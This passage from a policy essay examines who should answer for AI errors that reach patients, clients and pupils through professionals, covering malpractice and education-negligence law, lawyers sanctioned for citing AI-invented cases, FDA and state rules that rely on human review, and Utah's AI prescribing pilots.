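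If it succeeded, the patient might get nothing. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) considers this the deeper problem. Clinicians are unlikely to catch most of an AI's errors, particularly if their employer has told them that it performs better than they do, so patients will struggle to prove negligence. The article argues for compensating injured patients whether or not anyone was at fault. That would separate who pays from who is to blame, but it would also remove one reason to be careful unless something such as professional discipline replaced it.

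### Why pupils can rarely sue over bad teaching

A pupil who learns something false from an AI-written worksheet has almost no legal remedy in the United States. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man sued because he had graduated from high school reading at a fifth-grade level. A California appeal court rejected the claim, and New York's highest court rejected a similar one in 1979. Most other US courts have taken the same position.

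The reasons judges gave for rejecting claims over poor teaching apply equally well to AI. Teachers disagree about how to teach, so there is no settled standard of care. A pupil may fail to learn for many reasons, including illness, home life and lack of effort, so it is hard to prove that poor teaching was the cause. It would be even harder to prove that one wrong date in a worksheet had harmed a pupil. The courts also feared that such claims would overwhelm schools and draw judges into decisions about education policy.

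Students have a better chance in court when a school punishes them unfairly. The student at Adelphi University, for example, won because the university had mishandled his case. A false accusation of cheating may therefore end up in court, but a year of poor AI-written lessons almost certainly will not.

### Malpractice suits and incident reports

Court records so far contain very little about patients whom AI harmed through a doctor. Hogan Lovells finds little case law on who owes what to a patient injured in connection with an AI tool, and there seems to be no public count of malpractice suits in which AI played a part. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, often in private, and those that go to trial take years. Many of today's tools spread only after 2024, so lawsuits about them may not have reached judgment yet.

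The best-known suits involve people who used a chatbot without a professional. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder and repeatedly told him that his symptoms were not serious. He later nearly died of a blood clot in his lung, which his doctors attributed to long immobility. ArentFox Schiff counts more than 24 suits against chatbot developers in the 18 months to mid-2026, many of them over deaths.

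Court records do not show that using AI directly is more dangerous than using it through a doctor, because they can miss AI's role in a doctor's error. A chatbot user has the conversation saved on his phone and can show a court exactly what the AI told him. A patient whose doctor relied on AI may never find out that it was involved. Her lawyer will see a wrong diagnosis in the notes and sue over that, and the case will look like any other misdiagnosis case.

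Reports of faulty medical devices have similar gaps. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and the FDA warns against using the numbers to calculate how often devices fail. The system works best when a device visibly breaks. If an AI misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts its result, it may not occur to anyone that the software malfunctioned. Software that only drafts replies to patients is often not regulated as a device, so its errors need not be reported as device incidents.

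### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers' errors are much easier to count. A brief filed in court normally becomes part of the public record, and the opposing lawyer reads it and has every reason to look for mistakes. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. The lawyer who signed the brief is also personally responsible for it.

In the first famous example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers had stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

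Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since collected such cases from around the world. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Willison (2025) reported 116 cases in May 2025. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the database, reported 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. In mid-November, Hicks (2026) gave the count only as more than 2,000. Lee (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

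Of the 1,492 US entries in October, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only the entries with lawyers are relevant here, because in those cases the AI's errors reached the client through a professional.

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

That is about 17 a month in 2025 and 38 a month in 2026. Willison had hoped that publicity about the first case would teach lawyers and other professionals to be careful. It did not stop them all, even though the risk was well known and they faced personal penalties. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his own firm's AI subcommittee and still filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500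 and did not penalize the firm.

But the count can't show whether penalties make lawyers more careful, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch 20% of those, adding 200 entries to the database. The next year lawyers file 400,000, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts catch 30% of those. The database then gains 600 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though the share of documents with an invented case has halved.

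Both changes in this example are plausible. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain a doubling of cases on its own, but the figures don't measure how often they used it, and summer associates do not sign briefs. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin's database has made them easier to recognise. Social Science Space pointed out, when the total was 719, that the count was growing fast but was still tiny compared with the number of cases US courts handle.

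The penalties may also be too small to deter much. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour and costs a lawyer $300 in lost time, an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of containing an invented case, and the court catches half of these. Even if every lawyer who is caught pays $3,000, skipping the check costs an average of $15 in fines. Any deterrence must therefore come mostly from embarrassment, lost clients and the small risk of suspension.

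Courts have often punished dishonesty more severely than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said that prompt disclosure might have reduced the penalty. These rulings give lawyers a strong reason to admit an error once someone has noticed it, but less reason to look for errors beforehand.

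The database probably also misses subtler errors. An invented case is unusually easy to expose, but if an AI cites a real case and overlooks a better argument, the client may lose without anyone knowing why. Most of the errors that doctors, advisers and teachers pass on are more like the overlooked argument. Also, no opponent is paid to find fault with their work, so the lack of a similar database for these professions is little evidence of how often they pass on AI errors.

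## Whether oversight should target professionals, organisations or developers

Liability law mostly determines who pays after an error has done harm. Regulators can also try to stop errors before they reach clients, and several of their rules already rely on a professional to catch them. Two American rules remove another safeguard when a professional can check the AI's output.

### Rules that rely on a professional's check

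In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance published in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
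- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace his judgement.
- It lets him "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that he does not rely mainly on the software.

A program that looks for tumours on a mammogram is regulated as a medical device, but one that reads a patient's history and suggests an antibiotic may not be.

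To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data they used and how they validated the software, and that the software point out gaps in the patient's information. The FDA does not ask how often doctors reject a wrong recommendation. The exemption therefore protects patients only if doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation use it to catch errors. The evidence that they do is weak. In Spitzer's experiment, seeing an AI's reasoning did little to protect radiologists from its errors, and in Chanda's, an AI's citations could make its errors more convincing.

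The FDA says automation bias gets worse when a doctor has to act fast, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. That article is weak evidence, but newer experiments with doctors support the concern. They also suggest that the FDA draws the line in the wrong place, since the doctors in Qazi's trial followed planted errors even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

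The new guidance is looser than the 2022 version, under which exempt software had to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives only one, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The change probably reduces safety only slightly. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it topped a list than when it appeared alone, although the AI made different errors in the two formats.

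California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health and to explain how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

Legislators added the exemption for reviewed messages while debating the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version in which reviewed messages still had to carry the notice, though the notice could mention the review. That version also protected doctors from losing their licences merely for breaking the rule. According to the Medical Board of California (2024), the amendments dropped the notice for reviewed messages and made doctors answerable to the board for violations.

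In the earlier example based on Biro's experiment, about 13 of every 1,000 AI-drafted replies still contained a serious error after a physician's review. Under AB 3030, none of those 13 would need a notice, because a physician had reviewed them. A law firm warns on LexBlog that review could become a "rubber stamp" and that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. Clinics also have a reason to use the exemption freely, since people trust advice less when they know AI was involved. But a notice may not have protected patients much, because a label that says only that AI was involved seems to lower trust in good and bad advice alike.

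A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records it creates, following the state medical board's standards, and to tell their patients that they use it. The law depends on doctors having time for this review, but it does not limit how many records a hospital can give them.

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers and organisations. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits and override them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Software that marks pupils' work counts as high-risk, as do many AI medical devices, but investment advice is not listed as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as marking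 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the Act, overseers are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. Some clinicians in Jabbour's study apparently misread a withheld prediction even though they had confirmed they knew what it meant.

### The case for and against targeting professionals

The practical argument for regulating professionals is that the means to do it already exist. A medical board can investigate a complaint and take away a doctor's licence. The Medical Board of California (2026) applies the ordinary standard of care to the facts of each case, so it needs no new law to discipline a doctor who sends a dangerous AI draft.

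A professional's licence also covers their use of tools that nobody else supervises. If a doctor types a question into a chatbot on his own phone, his hospital may not know about it, and the developer may not know that he is a doctor. He also knows things about the patient that the hospital and the developer don't.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, makes an influential case against relying on human overseers. Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without fixing it.

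Green was writing about governments, and his pessimism about human checking goes too far for medicine. The physicians in Chanda's experiment fixed many more errors with the AI's help than they introduced, and clinicians at Penda rejected some of the AI's harmful advice. But Green's point about legitimacy applies well to the FDA's exemption and AB 3030. In both cases, a tool or message is exempt from another control because a human is expected to check it, and nobody has to show that the check works.

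A professional also sees too few cases to know how often a model fails. Suppose a doctor has read 500 drafts and catches a third of the errors in them. He will have noticed one or two errors if 1% of drafts contain one, and three or four if 2% do. He can't tell from so few that one model is twice as dangerous as another, so he can't adjust how carefully he checks each one.

Professional discipline is also slow. It usually begins with a complaint, and a patient who doesn't know that AI drafted her doctor's message is unlikely to complain that he didn't check it carefully enough.

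### Hospitals, advisory firms and schools

A hospital with 50 such doctors could find out which model is worse. Together they would read 25,000 drafts and notice about 83 errors at the lower rate or 167 at the higher one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. But the hospital would have to collect the errors, and most of its doctors would need a quick way to report them.

Organisations also control how much time professionals have to check AI output. Suppose six doctors share 300 AI-drafted replies a day, and comparing a draft with the patient's record takes two minutes. Each doctor needs 100 minutes a day to check 50 drafts. If the clinic allows only 25 minutes, the doctor has 30 seconds per draft, and the threat of discipline can't give them more time.

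Some of the best evidence for any form of oversight comes from changes that organisations made. At Penda, clinicians ignored fewer of the AI's alerts after managers coached them individually. In the Swedish screening trial, the programme decided which scans went to two radiologists and which to one. A hospital can also have doctors record their own view before they see the AI's, which few would do unless told to.

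Green recommends requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before it begins, and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. Applied to a hospital, this would mean testing its doctors with the tool instead of just stating that a doctor reviews everything.

Organisations often buy AI to save time, and careful checking uses up some of that saving, so they may prefer a quick review that satisfies the rules. They can also pass responsibility back to the professional, as Adelphi University's integrity officer did by recording a violation as the professor's finding.

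The size of the organisation also matters. Brokerages must already have a supervisory system, but many registered investment advisers work alone, so a duty on the firm would fall on the adviser anyway. A small school can't test a language model itself, so a school district or national body would have to do it.

### Developers

Only the developer can change the model, and a correction reaches every user. Models can differ greatly. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o made many fewer correct diagnoses when a doctor gave it misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. No training course for doctors has produced an improvement comparable to the difference between these models.

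The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much a better model would help. In it, an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor who accepted 60% of its wrong advice together made 10.4 errors per 100 patients.

| Change | Errors per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4 |
| The doctor accepts half as much wrong advice (30%) | 8.0 |
| The AI makes half as many errors (5%) | 7.2 |
| The AI makes half as many errors, but the doctor relaxes and accepts 80% of its wrong advice | 8.0 |

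Improving the AI helps more here than improving the doctor, unless the doctor then checks its answers less. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did check less when they had a better AI, which is one reason to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

Developers know little about the client and seldom learn whether an answer turned out to be right. A general chatbot also has too many uses for its developer to test them all. Approvals can go out of date as well. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

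These arguments support dividing the duties according to what each party can do. Developers should test for known faults such as sycophancy and tell buyers when a model changes. Where there is an employer of any size, it should have to show that its staff can catch the tool's errors in the time they have. Professionals should remain answerable for facts about the client that only they know, and for using tools they adopted on their own. Making professionals answerable for everything would be simpler, but it would put most of the burden on the people least able to change things.

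### Which measures researchers have tested

Few of the measures that people propose have been through a trial that counted the errors reaching clients.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Employers and professional bodies | Trained doctors still accepted planted errors; the trial had no untrained group |
| Coaching on ignored alerts | Employers | Clinicians at Penda left fewer alerts unresolved after coaching, which Penda did not randomise |
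| Warnings on doubtful advice | Developers or employers | Raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points in a randomised trial with planted errors |
| Testing professional and AI together before use | Employers | Common in research; untested as a condition of use |
| Routine planted errors | Employers | Untested in clinics as a way to protect patients |
| Limits on review workload | Employers or regulators | Only proposed |
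| Error reporting across sites | Regulators or developers | Exists for medical devices; its effect on AI errors is unknown |
| Disclosure to clients | Professionals | Tested for its effect on trust, not on the number of errors caught |

Testing doctors and AI together would answer the question that the FDA's guidance leaves open. A doctor using an AI does not always get better results than the AI alone, so a hospital that tests only the AI may misjudge the results its patients will get.

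A good joint test of doctors and AI takes a lot of the doctors' time. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors 1,000 past cases with known answers and an AI that is wrong in 10% of them. If the doctors accept 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, the true acceptance rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With an AI that is wrong in only 2% of cases, the hospital would need 5,000 cases for the same precision, or 167 hours of doctors' time at two minutes per case. Planting errors makes the test much shorter, but doctors may become more suspicious when errors are common.

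Planted errors could also become a routine check. Airport software already tests baggage screeners this way by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into an X-ray. In a clinic, the software would occasionally put a known error into a draft and stop the message if the doctor tried to send it. A doctor who handles 100 drafts a week, one of them with a planted error, would see about 45 planted errors a year. That is enough to estimate the doctor's miss rate to within about 14 percentage points, and a hospital with 50 such doctors could estimate its overall miss rate to within about two points.

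Planted errors are less certain to make doctors more alert. If 1% of drafts already contain an error, planting one in every 100 drafts doubles the rate, but errors remain rare, and people are bad at noticing rare things. Planting more would take more of doctors' time. The measure is therefore more promising for testing whether checking works than for improving it.

Limiting how many AI drafts a professional reviews could plausibly reduce missed errors, since people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. But no trial seems to have measured how the number of drafts affects how many errors professionals miss. A regulator that set a limit now would have to guess the number, and a low limit would remove much of the reason to use AI.

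Reporting across sites would help most with rare errors in a widely used model. Suppose an AI gives dangerous advice in one reply out of 5,000. A clinic that sends 2,000 replies a year will have a case about once every two and a half years and will probably treat it as an isolated slip. Five hundred such clinics will have 200 cases a year between them. Even if doctors notice only a third of these and report only a tenth of those, six or seven reports will arrive each year, and someone who reads them together could spot the pattern.

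The duty to report device incidents does not cover software that the FDA exempts. As a result, the tools that depend most on a doctor's review produce the least information about whether that review fails.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying an arrangement in which doctors review less of an AI's work as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with their phones, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

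| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human |

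To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

The pilot has safeguards besides review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. If a serious adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full human review. The company says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

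Utah also divides responsibility. Each prescription is issued under a physician's licence, even in the last stage, when no doctor will have looked at most of them. That could make the physician a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little control over. But the company's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and forbids it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of use. The company must also insure itself against such claims or set aside its own funds to cover them.

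### What error rate the reviews could detect

The first 100 patients are an imprecise test of whether the AI meets the 95% agreement target. If physicians would disagree with 7% of its prescriptions in the long run, it would still have a 29% chance of reaching the target by luck. If they would disagree with 10%, the chance would be 6%. Agreement is also different from accuracy, because a physician who sees the AI's plan before judging the case may adopt its mistake.

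Serious errors are harder to measure because they should be rare. The table shows what the state could conclude if reviewers found no serious errors. The last two rows assume 1,000 prescriptions a month, since the real volume is unknown. If the true error rate were above the figure in the right-hand column, the review would have had at least a 95% chance of including a faulty prescription.

| Review that finds no serious error | Cases reviewed | Highest plausible error rate |
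|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 100 | 3% |
| Stage 2 | 500 | 0.6% |
| One month of stage 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Nine months of stage 3 | 900 | 0.33% |

Stage 3 could last at most about nine months within the one-year agreement. Even if no errors were recorded in that time, about 30 of the 9,000 patients could have received a seriously wrong prescription.

The sample is even weaker protection for individual patients. Each faulty prescription has a one in ten chance of being sampled, however many the AI issues. Reviewers are therefore more likely than not to see a serious error only after the AI has made seven, and they have a 95% chance only after it has made 29. If they overlook two thirds of the errors they review, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, the AI would have to make 21 and 89 errors for them to have the same chances of noticing one.

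Acne is a fairly safe condition for taking this risk. Patients will usually complain if a cream irritates their skin, and a physician reviews every reported side effect. The sample matters most for errors that patients wouldn't notice, such as an ineffective cream for a condition the AI has mistaken for acne. Weekly check-ins with patients should catch some of these, but a similar pilot for blood-pressure drugs would have far more unnoticed errors.

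An earlier Utah pilot shows that the rate at which physicians agree with an AI depends on how a state counts agreement. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has assessed requests to renew existing prescriptions, with physicians checking each one in the first phase. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed 91% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician approved it.

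That test is lenient. If two physicians each independently approved half of all unsafe renewals, 75% of those renewals would get at least one approval. The second physicians may well have been right that their colleagues were too cautious, but the 91% is the better measure of agreement. It would fall short of the 95% that the acne pilot requires. The sample was also small, and the company's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent review.

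Because Utah made its agreement with a company, it initially left out the body that oversees doctors. In a letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the renewal pilot only afterwards and asked for the pilot to be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused but has since formed a working group with the board to discuss new proposals.

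The state has also corrected a weakness in the renewal pilot. Physicians could originally stop checking each renewal in advance after the first 250 prescriptions, an average of little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on the company's list. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before those checks can stop. The acne pilot has a similar problem with groups of patients. If 5% of patients have a skin type that the AI reads badly, only about five of the first 100 will have it. Even if those five prescriptions contain no errors, the error rate for that group could be as high as 45%.
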